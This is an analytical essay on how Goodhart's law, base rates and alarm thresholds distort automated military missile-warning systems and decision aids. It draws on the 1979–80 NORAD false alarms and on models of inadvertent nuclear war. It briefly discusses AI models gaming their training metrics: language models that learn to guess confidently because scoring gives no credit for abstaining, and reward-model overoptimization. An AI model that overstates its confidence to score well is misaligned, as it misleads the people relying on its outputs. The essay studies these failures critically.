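# How proxy indicators mislead automated military warning systems and decision aids in a crisis

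## What warning systems measure, and what Goodhart's law says about it

Governments build military warning systems to learn of an attack early enough to respond. In these systems, satellites and radars watch for missiles, intelligence services watch for preparations, software sorts the incoming data, and officers judge what it means. The people running them most want to know whether an opponent has decided to attack, but they cannot observe that directly, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. This works well enough most of the time. But a proxy that tracked the threat when someone chose it can stop doing so once people build, tune or reward a system for doing well on that proxy. Economists found the same problem in monetary policy and called it Goodhart's law.

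Tactical warning is notice that an attack is already under way, and it usually comes from sensors. Strategic warning is notice that an opponent is preparing to attack, and it usually comes from many small pieces of evidence that analysts gather over weeks or months. But a 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, which controls the American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", perhaps only minutes away. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, points out that this definition conflates the two ideas.

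### From a flash to a decision

A suspected missile launch is the easiest warning to follow from start to finish. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators after a run of false alerts, describes the American process in detail, and the outline of that process has changed little since. A satellite picks up the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, and the system compares it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. In effect, the comparison yields a score for how missile-like the flash is. The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alarm or recommends action.

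Strategic Command's instruction, which Hayes quotes, divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking an event out of a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out, from the object's direction and location, whether it threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. Software that does any of this and leaves the decision to a person is a decision aid. That person may not check the evidence closely, because people tend to accept an aid's output instead, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

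In 1980, people reviewed missile warnings in three kinds of conference. Duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference to review ambiguous signals. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, thought a threat was possible, he called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed in that time, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, so most of the work consisted of examining signals and dismissing them.

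Officers have very little time to assess a warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine can take less. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the U.S. response to a Russian attack. The timeline is Blair's own reconstruction, and he was a former missile launch officer and a critic of plans for quick launch. In it, a satellite detects the hot plume one minute after launch. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must report their confidence in the threat as none, medium or high. If they report medium or high, staff alert the president, who hears a briefing around the ninth minute and has until about the seventeenth to decide. Russian warheads start to explode at 27 to 30 minutes.

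In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and the fifteenth minute. American practice relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that sensors working on different physical principles should confirm an attack warning. But here the teams first state their confidence on infrared evidence alone, and the radar evidence arrives while the president is already deliberating. Earlier systems left even less time. The first early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The satellites of the early 1970s added time and also made it more practical to launch missiles before incoming ones could destroy them.

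### Why every step uses a proxy

A hot plume is a good proxy for a missile because a rocket motor almost always produces one, but Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, give similar infrared readings. A missile launch is itself only a proxy for an attack, since armies also fire missiles in tests and in training. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that artificial intelligence may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context that would show whether a launch is a real threat.

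Strategic warning relies on indicators. An indicator is a proxy on a warning list, an observable event that analysts think becomes more likely before an attack. A full blood bank could be one, because an army that expects casualties will stock up on blood, but a successful donor campaign can also fill a blood bank.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept a long list of warning signs for the collection effort known as RYAN. *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) included an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, lights on in government offices on evenings and Sundays, officials suddenly leaving receptions, and bans on military leave. Each of these would plausibly come before a war, but a budget crisis would also fill the White House car park. The easiest indicators to collect tend to be the furthest from the decision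 to attack. An agent on the street can count cars but has almost no chance of seeing an order to launch the missiles, which was also on the list and is about as direct as an indicator can be.

Air defence crews must also judge intent, which is harder. A radar track records an object's successive positions. A ship's crew may read an approaching aircraft's descending track as a sign of hostile intent, because an aircraft might descend to attack, but airliners also descend to land. Newer software uses much the same type of evidence. Agahi describes a machine-learning program, one that learns its rules from examples, which the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Those features are much better evidence of what the object is than of why somebody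 launched it.

*Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 paper from the American defence research organisation CNA, distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which capture the result a commander wants, from measures of performance, which only correlate with it. Measures of effectiveness are harder to manipulate, but they are also harder to obtain, and sometimes nobody can define them, so analysts settle for measures of performance.

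### False positives, false negatives and the fear of surprise

A false positive is an alarm, or a hostile classification, when there is no attack or hostile object. A false negative is a real attack or hostile object that the system misses. Changing the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a system scores each flash from 0 to 100 for its likeness to a missile plume, and the operators lower the threshold from 90 to 60. The system will catch more missiles with faint or unfamiliar plumes, but fires and sunlight will also set off more false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better sensor, better software or a second source of evidence. According to Strategic Command's instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

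A service that fears surprise will lean towards false positives because a missed attack would do more harm than a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater wrote that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, so a missed warning might leave few means of recovering. They wanted a system "sensitive enough so as to not miss any missile launches", but recognised that it must not swamp its operators. When false data in June 1980 sent American bomber crews running to start their engines, the senators judged the move prudent. The crews later shut the engines down and went back to barracks, which was far less serious than losing the bombers on the ground would have been.

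The instruction's terms also treat a missed missile as worse than a false alarm. If a crew watching for missiles in a regional theatre of war reports one that did not exist, it sends a cancellation and the error is termed a "false report", while an operator's failure to report a real missile is a "mission failure". Theatre commanders have gone further and adopted "assured" warning, under which crews report as fast as possible and accept more false reports, because short-range missiles arrive so soon. For a nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is fast, accurate and unambiguous all at once. Hayes doubts that this is possible, and thinks that a system built on the assumption of unambiguous information may mislead the people who depend on it.

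*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting for more evidence. The right choice depends on the probability of each scenario and the consequences of each kind of mistake. False alarms do little harm only if the response to them can be reversed, as when pilots start their engines and then shut them down. A ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch. Procedures also change in a crisis. In peacetime, a theatre crew member must take two separate actions to release a missile report, as a guard against accidents. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one, which saves seconds but removes a check when other people are most likely to act on a mistaken report.

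### Goodhart's law, and where the pressure comes from

The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward his law in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that several central banks tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by choosing monetary measures that had kept a stable relationship with it and making those measures their targets. In most cases the relationship broke down. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

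Strathern's version of the law is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more useful here because it mentions pressure, and a warning system does not obviously apply any. A central bank that targets the money supply changes how banks and borrowers behave, but a satellite that detects hot plumes does not affect rockets or fires. Observation alone leaves the relationship between plume and missile unchanged. So before blaming Goodhart's law for a bad warning, one has to find out who or what was optimising on the proxy, and there are at least four places to look.

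Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a numerical loss, so the measure is the target by definition. The model will learn whatever patterns in its examples lower that loss. They cite a study in which researchers tried to predict strokes from medical records and found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records showed who had gone to a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, not who had suffered one, so the model had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care. A classifier trained on recordings of past missile tests could go wrong in the same way by learning features specific to one test range, and its developers might not notice if their test data came from that range too.

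Goodhart's law can also apply when people tune a warning threshold. Engineers may adjust it until the system does well on a set of past events, and so fit it to chance features of those events. Commanders may treat the number of alarms as a target and raise the threshold until the monthly count looks respectable. A low count is then no longer evidence that the system is accurate. The law does not apply when everyone knowingly chooses a low threshold. That threshold will produce false positives, but the service has agreed to accept them, and the proxy still means what it did before.

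The people who report indicators can also distort them. CNA cites the body counts of the Vietnam War and the readiness rates of present-day fighter aircraft as measures that people manipulated once rewards depended on them. An intelligence officer who earns credit for each indicator reported has a reason to report lit windows, whether or not he thinks they mean anything. Headquarters then receives a count that reflects its own demand for reports as well as the enemy's activity.

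An enemy may manipulate the indicators that a warning system measures. If it knows that its troop trains are being counted, it can run them at night or send empty ones in the wrong direction. Civilian scoring systems face a milder version of this problem. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) analyses models that allocate resources such as consumer credit, and finds that statisticians who ignore the cost of manipulation design their models badly for society as a whole. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which over-optimising a metric fails, only one of which requires an adversary.

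### Telling a Goodhart-style failure from other errors

Goodhart's law is easy to over-apply, because almost any false alarm can be described as a proxy that misled somebody. A stricter test is to classify the error by its cause. It is a Goodhart-style failure if a training process, an engineer, a reporter or an opponent selected on the proxy, and the error would not have happened without that selection. It is an ordinary proxy error if nobody had optimised anything and the proxy was misleading anyway, as when sunlight looks like a plume. If the signal came from a failed component, a software fault or a mix-up in handling the data, the fault is in the system rather than the proxy.

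The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 are good cases for trying out the test. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report, which is an ordinary proxy error. In November someone inadvertently fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers, which is a breakdown in handling. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of the launches produced an unusual picture of the area under threat. This was also a proxy error, because the missiles were real but weren't part of an attack. In June a communications computer sent out false numbers of attacking missiles, although no sensor had detected anything. Investigators traced the fault to a single chip, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also reports.

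At least as Hart and Goldwater describe them, none of the four cases involved selection on a proxy. The same is true of many cases that writers commonly cite as warnings about automated systems. They are good evidence that warning systems produce false alarms and that people sometimes catch them in time, but weak evidence for Goodhart's law.

The distinction also affects how a system can be repaired. Technicians can replace a faulty chip, and radar can reveal that sunlight fooled an infrared sensor. But if developers trained two classifiers on the same unrepresentative data, the second may well repeat the first one's mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

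Some cases will be hard to classify. Showing that selection caused an error requires knowing how people built and tuned the system, or what they rewarded, and armed forces seldom publish that. Causes can also combine, as when a part breaks and an officer trained to trust the display acts on what it shows. When the record is inconclusive, it is safer to assume that a proxy failed for some ordinary reason, since that claim needs less evidence.

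## What theory predicts about proxies, base rates and thresholds

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that selecting on a proxy can cause errors. The four often occur together. They start from a regulator, here a warning service, that keeps only the cases where its proxy for some goal is above a cutoff. Most of their examples concern schools and wind speeds, so the military examples below are hypothetical.

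### Four ways for a proxy to break down

The regressional variant can occur with any inexact proxy, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental. Suppose a warning centre scores 500 garrisons every morning by their radio traffic and reports the ten highest scores. Recorded traffic goes up when troops prepare to move, but also when the weather is bad or a clerk logs the same message twice. The top ten garrisons will tend to have both some real activity and some error that raised their scores, so a commander who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the danger.

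In the extremal variant, selection leads into a range where nobody has checked the relationship between the proxy and the target. Suppose engineers develop an infrared detector from an archive of moderately bright flashes, in which the brighter ones were more often missiles. Analysts short of time then look at the brightest flashes first. But the very brightest might come from exploding gas pipelines, and the archive contained no examples of these. The engineers may have fitted too simple a curve, or the relationship itself may change at high brightness. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes. The second is harder to guard against, since even a perfect fit to the archive would not reveal it.

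The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action changes what the proxy means. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. A military equivalent would be a country that counts its rival's dispersed bombers, because dispersal has come before hostile moves in the past, and puts its own bombers on alert when the count rises. The rival notices and disperses more of its aircraft. Without any attempt at deception, the count rises again, but it now reflects the first country's alert as well as the rival's intentions.

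Deception belongs to the adversarial variant, in which someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Suppose an opponent knows that an air defence computer flags small, fast, low-flying objects. It sends cheap drones that fit the description every night for a month, until the exhausted crew raises the threshold, and then it sends cruise missiles. People on the same side can also exploit a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this variant the "cobra effect", named after a bounty on dead cobras that supposedly led people in colonial India to breed them. An intelligence officer who earns credit for each indicator he reports has a similar incentive.

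Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that the variants tend to appear one after another as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional errors first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, a warning system could pass years of routine testing while encountering only the mildest errors. Adversarial failures are particularly hard to find early because an opponent has good reason to wait until testing is over. Laboratory evidence on these failures is also limited. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when developers optimise a model against a learned score, was not expected to capture adversarial effects because its models were too weak to use such strategies. It cautions against extrapolating from its results for the same reason.

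### How much of an extreme reading is noise

The regressional variant can be written as M = G + noise, where M is the reading, G is the true level of threat, and the noise is everything else that affects the reading. Suppose G and the noise are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the sensor reads 4, the threat could be 4 with no noise, or 0 with noise of 4, but each of those requires one very unusual value. Two moderately unusual values are much more likely, and the expected threat is 2.

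The general formula for independent normal variables is:

expected G = M × (variance of G) ÷ (variance of G + variance of noise)

Suppose the true threat level and the sensor's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When the sensor reads 4, the expected threat level is 2, and the chance that the true level is 4 or more is only about 0.2%. The sensor's errors average out to zero across all readings, but among high readings they are positive on average.

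An analyst who knows the formula can correct for this by halving the reading. Sometimes a correction can remove nearly all the noise. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a sensor that is always wrong by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal probability, while the true value is rarely far from 0. A reading of 9 must then mean −1 or 19, and 19 is practically impossible, so the true value is almost certainly −1. But they point out that such corrections are often too hard to compute, and work only if the analyst's assumptions about the world are close to the truth. An analyst who assumes the wrong distribution for the noise will confidently apply the wrong correction.

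The shape of the noise distribution matters a great deal at the extremes. With normal noise, an error ten standard deviations from the average practically never occurs, but heavy-tailed noise occasionally produces huge errors. If the threat is still standard normal but an error of twice the size is 16 times rarer, a reading of 10 implies an expected threat of about 0.4, and a reading of 20 implies about 0.2. Beyond a certain point, a more alarming reading is evidence of a larger error and hardly any evidence of a threat.

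El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results of this kind for noise that is independent of the goal. They study the correlation between M and G among only the highest values of M. They use the term weak Goodhart when that correlation falls to about zero, so that raising M further is useless, and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative, so that raising M further does harm.

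| Goal | Noise | Among the highest values of M |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the expected goal levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the expected goal rises and then falls back to its ordinary average |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
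| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution, and the results assume that its tail is thin enough for the variance to be finite. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed noise. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means selecting no fewer than the top 14%. Warning systems select a far smaller fraction. By the same rule, a system that raised an alarm on one reading in 1,000 would need a correlation of about 0.9999995.

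Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the noise are independent. Their first result covers a normal goal and normal noise, where the goal varies more than the noise. At a high reading M, the expected goal is roughly M × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the noise and c is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The expected goal keeps growing as M grows, even though the correlation between the goal and the reading fades to zero among the top readings, so they call this case benign.

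The condition on the variances guarantees that a + c is positive. Without it, a + c can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, a reading of 4 implies an expected threat of −1, which is below average. A warning service could face this situation if its opponent went silent before real attacks and made a lot of noise when bluffing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case combines a light-tailed goal with heavy-tailed noise, and the largest errors tend to come when the goal is smallest. As the reading rises, the expected goal falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the noise has a somewhat lighter tail, so tail thickness alone does not determine how bad the effect will be. This is one constructed example and does not show that dependence between noise and goal is generally so harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example, in which the expected goal falls without limit even though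 the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. A sensor's average error and typical error, which a test report would normally give, are therefore not enough to interpret its most alarming readings.

Neither paper measures the noise in a real sensor, but the November 1979 incident, when simulated attack data entered NORAD's computers, at least resembles a heavy-tailed error. The system's errors were usually small, but that day it showed an entire attack that wasn't happening.

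### What one alarm means

An attack either happens or does not, so for a single alarm it is more natural to work with probabilities than with levels of threat. Three quantities matter. The base rate is how often attacks occur before anyone considers the system's evidence. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that do. Bayes' rule combines them:

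P(attack given alarm) = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose the sensor watches in separate windows of time and an attack occurs in 1 window out of 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet windows. Then:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.00001 × 0.99) + (0.99999 × 0.001)] ≈ 0.0098

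Even with a sensor this accurate, an alarm therefore means only about a 1% chance of attack. In 10 million windows there will be 100 attacks, and the sensor will catch 99 of them. It will also raise false alarms in 0.1% of the nearly 10 million quiet windows, or about 10,000 times, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms will be real.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is if the threat is real than if it is not. Here it is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the odds before the alarm, about 1 to 100,000, by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 101 after it. The alarm is strong evidence that raises the probability of a real threat almost a thousandfold, but from a very low starting point.

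If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, it will repeat only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms and confirm 98 of the 99 real ones. When both sensors raise the alarm, the probability of attack is then 98 out of 108, or about 91%.

If the second sensor shares the first one's error half the time, perhaps because both process their data with the same software, it will repeat about 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and the probability that a double alarm is real drops to about 2%. The second sensor then adds almost nothing, but the officer on duty sees two alarms whether or not the sensors' errors are independent. Even if the sensors share an error in just one of every 100 false alarms, the probability is about 47%, roughly half of what independence would give. Dual phenomenology requires sensors that use different physical principles, to try to keep the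 fraction of shared errors small.

### Why a crisis changes the answer

In a crisis the base rate rises, but people easily overlook that the false-alarm rate may rise too, through the causal variant. Each side puts forces on alert, moves its missile launchers and flies more patrols, and these precautions can set off the other side's indicators.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the base rate rises a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000 and mutual alerts raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%, while the detection rate stays at 99%. A million windows would contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 990 of them and give 49,950 false alarms in the other 999,000 windows. The probability that an alarm is real would be 990 out of 50,940, or about 2%.

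An officer who assumes the alarm still works as it did in peacetime would expect only 999 false alarms. He would calculate that 990 of 1,989 alarms were real, and put the chance of attack at about 50%. His estimate of the political danger and his arithmetic are correct, and his only mistake is using the peacetime likelihood ratio of 990, when mutual alerts have reduced it to about 20.

| Illustrative case | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
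|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 1% |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% each | about 91% |
| Peacetime, two sensors that share half their errors | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% each | about 2% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 2% |
| Crisis, as the officer calculates it | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (out of date) | about 50% |

How far this applies depends on the type of proxy. A fiftyfold increase in the false-alarm rate seems quite possible for a count of troop movements or of aircraft near a border, because an alert involves such movements. It is harder to believe for an infrared satellite, because a crisis does not change how sunlight reflects off clouds. If the false-alarm rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the right answer would be about 33%, and the officer's 50% would be a much smaller mistake.

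Confirmation from a second sensor is also weaker evidence in a crisis. If two independent sensors each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, a double alarm in the crisis would mean about a 28% chance of attack, compared with 91% in peacetime. Even the 28% figure assumes independence, which is doubtful when the mutual alert is setting off both sensors.

An official procedure can build in the officer's mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair, the former launch officer, on how NORAD weighed its evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. In a tense period the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to justify that assessment. The rule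 in effect treats political tension as another independent sensor. Tension is a good reason to raise the base rate, but if it is also generating the alarms, the rule counts it twice. Blair added that in a nuclear crisis NORAD could count even an unexplained sensor failure as a positive indication, in case saboteurs had caused it.

### How the fear of a miss lowers the threshold

A 2% chance of attack may still justify an alarm. That depends on how bad the two possible errors are. Write p for the probability of attack given the evidence, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Raising the alarm is better when the first is larger, which happens when:

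p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm at any probability above 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 50%.

Sensors produce scores, so engineers need to turn this into a threshold on the score. By Bayes' rule, the condition is the same as requiring the likelihood ratio of the score to exceed:

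[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The first bracket is very large when attacks are rare, which raises the threshold, and the second is very small when people greatly fear a miss, which lowers it. To show the size of both effects, this example assumes a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for quiet windows and on 4 for attacks. The best threshold is then as follows.

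| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold score | False alarms | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.9 | about 1 in 2 million quiet windows | 19% |
| 1,000 times greater | 3.2 | about 1 in 1,200 | 80% |
| 100,000 times greater | 2.0 | about 1 in 44 | 98% |

No government would accept the first row, in which the system misses four out of five attacks to avoid false alarms. A government that fears a miss will choose a row further down the table, which is rational if it has correctly weighed the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. But an alarm then becomes weaker evidence of an attack. Its likelihood ratio falls from nearly 1,000 in the second row to 43 in the third.

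Because the formula multiplies the two brackets, a hundredfold rise in the base rate during a crisis lowers the threshold as much as a fear of attack that multiplies the harm assigned to a miss by a hundred. A service in the second row in peacetime should therefore move to the third row's threshold if the base rate reaches 1 in 1,000. Its false alarms would then become nearly 30 times more frequent even if the opponent did nothing. What an officer learned in peacetime about how far to trust an alarm may therefore no longer hold, because his own side has sensibly lowered the threshold. He can avoid this problem if he sees the score, since a score of 5 is equally strong evidence under either threshold, but an alarm light shows only that the score reached the threshold.

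Different responses also need different thresholds. A low probability of attack is enough to justify starting bomber engines, because crews can shut them down again. A 2% chance would justify a missile launch only if failing to launch under a real attack were at least 49 times as bad as launching by mistake. At 50%, a launch would be justified if the two errors were about equally bad. A government whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can still retaliate later, so missing a warning would be less harmful than fear may lead its leaders to believe.

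### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

The threshold formula needs a real probability. Many machine-learning classifiers report a number that looks like one and may behave like one in testing. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so reports made with 90% confidence are correct nine times out of ten. A classifier can lose its calibration under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of development or testing.

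A small example shows how. Suppose a classifier judges flashes by brightness on a scale where every training example fell between 0 and 8, and training settled on the formula:

P(missile) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (brightness − 5)))

This formula gives 50% at a brightness of 5 and about 98% at 7, which may fit the training examples well. If a burning refinery then produces a brightness of 15, the formula gives more than 99.9999%, although no training example was anywhere near 15. In this kind of model, confidence rises with distance from the dividing line between the categories, regardless of distance from the training data. Larger, far more complicated models can fail in a similar way. A classifier with a fixed list of categories, such as missile, airliner and fighter, will usually divide 100% of the probability among them even when the object is a balloon.

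Because attacks are rare, developers may train a classifier on data that are half attacks and half quiet periods, so that it has enough attacks to learn from. A confidence of 90% on such data corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If real attacks occur in 1 window out of 100,000, the actual probability of an attack is about 1 in 11,000. Anyone who knows both base rates can easily correct the figure, but someone who sees only "90%" on a screen has no indication that it needs correcting.

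The way developers score a system can make overconfidence worse. Kalai and co-authors argued in 2025 that language models learn to give confident guesses partly because the usual tests give no credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who train or choose models on that score will favour the ones that guess. Taking nine points off for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above 90% confidence, a threshold that works like the alarm threshold but with different penalties. Their argument concerns question answering, but it would plausibly apply to an aid that summarises intercepted messages if developers scored it the same way. This would also be a Goodhart-style failure by the strict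 test, because selection on a score would cause the guessing.

Testing on stored data will not reveal all of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that such tests miss changes that a system causes once people use it. They illustrate this with a simple simulation of a program whose content recommendations gradually shift a user's tastes. The measure used to choose between versions of the program underestimated how strongly tastes would shift. Across 100,000 versions, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version it ranked first scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They caution that the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. However, a warning system has a comparable feedback loop, because its alarms lead to alerts, which change what its sensors detect next.

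### Published estimates for nuclear warning

A few researchers have tried to estimate the risk from false alarms in real nuclear warning systems. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from an alarm to a launch using false-alarm data from NORAD. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about 50% of lengthy crises.

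That figure depends on a policy of launch on warning. As Barrett and colleagues use the term, this means leaders can decide to launch before the incoming missiles land, based on warnings from one type of sensor. Under launch under attack, they wait for warnings from both satellites and radars. Wallace and colleagues cited evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into launch on warning in a serious crisis, but did not estimate how likely such a crisis was. Barrett and colleagues describe the 50% as the chance of a serious unresolved alarm that would put a leader under great pressure to launch, which is different from the chance of a nuclear war.

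The definition of a false alarm is another weak point. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm, even though some concerned Soviet test launches. The number of conferences had been growing, but Marsh pointed out that the sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The conference count was therefore a poor proxy for error. In her own model, accidental war was not very probable with a policy of launch under attack, but significantly more likely with launch on warning.

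Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model, detailed in a preprint of their article. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. For an inadvertent launch, a false alarm must occur, officers must promote it to the highest level of conference, and a leader must decide to fire. For each path to disaster, the model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability of each further step, then adds up the paths to get the total rate. It treats false alarms as random events that arrive at a constant average rate.

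Time matters because officers may not resolve an alarm before the leader has to decide. If they take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader has w minutes to decide, the model gives a chance of e^(−w/y) that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline. The preprint's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. For an apparent attack on the United States by land-based missiles, with launch on warning, its most likely value for w is about 20 minutes, which gives a chance of about 0.3%. For an apparent submarine attack, w is 3.25 minutes and the chance is about 40%. The preprint assumes that Russia's leader would have practically no time to decide in the submarine case.

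The other inputs are much less certain:

- A US-Russian crisis has a most likely probability of 2% a year, which amounts to counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years. It lasts between 13 and 30 days.
- The rates of false alarms come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences.
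- In a crisis, a leader who faces a top-level false alarm may launch with any probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely, because history offers no case to learn from.
- In calm periods the only relevant case is the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Russian leaders considered launching and did not.

The preprint uses these inputs to estimate a mean probability of inadvertent nuclear war of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The 90% range is then 0.001% to 5%, a 5,000-fold difference.

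The estimates depend heavily on the assumption about how likely leaders are to launch. For a leader who faces a top-level false alarm in a crisis, the model gives equal weight to every probability of launch from 0 to 1, which averages to one half. For calm periods, one case without a launch lowers the average only to one third. Using 1 in 100 for a crisis instead would cut that part of the risk fiftyfold, and no evidence could settle which figure is more realistic. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such choices probably overstate some of the inputs. They also warn that the model may understate the total risk, since it leaves out many possible ways to fail. In a crisis, the model makes officers readier to believe an alarm, but it omits the increase in false alarms that the crisis calculation above includes.

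Barrett and colleagues checked their result in two ways, neither very demanding. First, 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual probability above about 8%, but hardly anyone would have proposed a figure that high. Second, their median is close to an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, who put the failure rate of deterrence from all causes at about 1% a year. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis partly from Hellman.

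### The rates that theory cannot supply

Bayes' rule and the threshold formula are not in dispute, but they are hard to apply because both need rates as inputs. The detection rate is probably the easiest to measure, because other countries test missiles and, as Marsh noted, NORAD used those launches to test its own system. Warning services could calculate their peacetime false-alarm rates from their own logs, but according to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD had released none since the mid-1980s. Outsiders also have no figures for how often two sensors share an error or how heavy the tails of the noise are.

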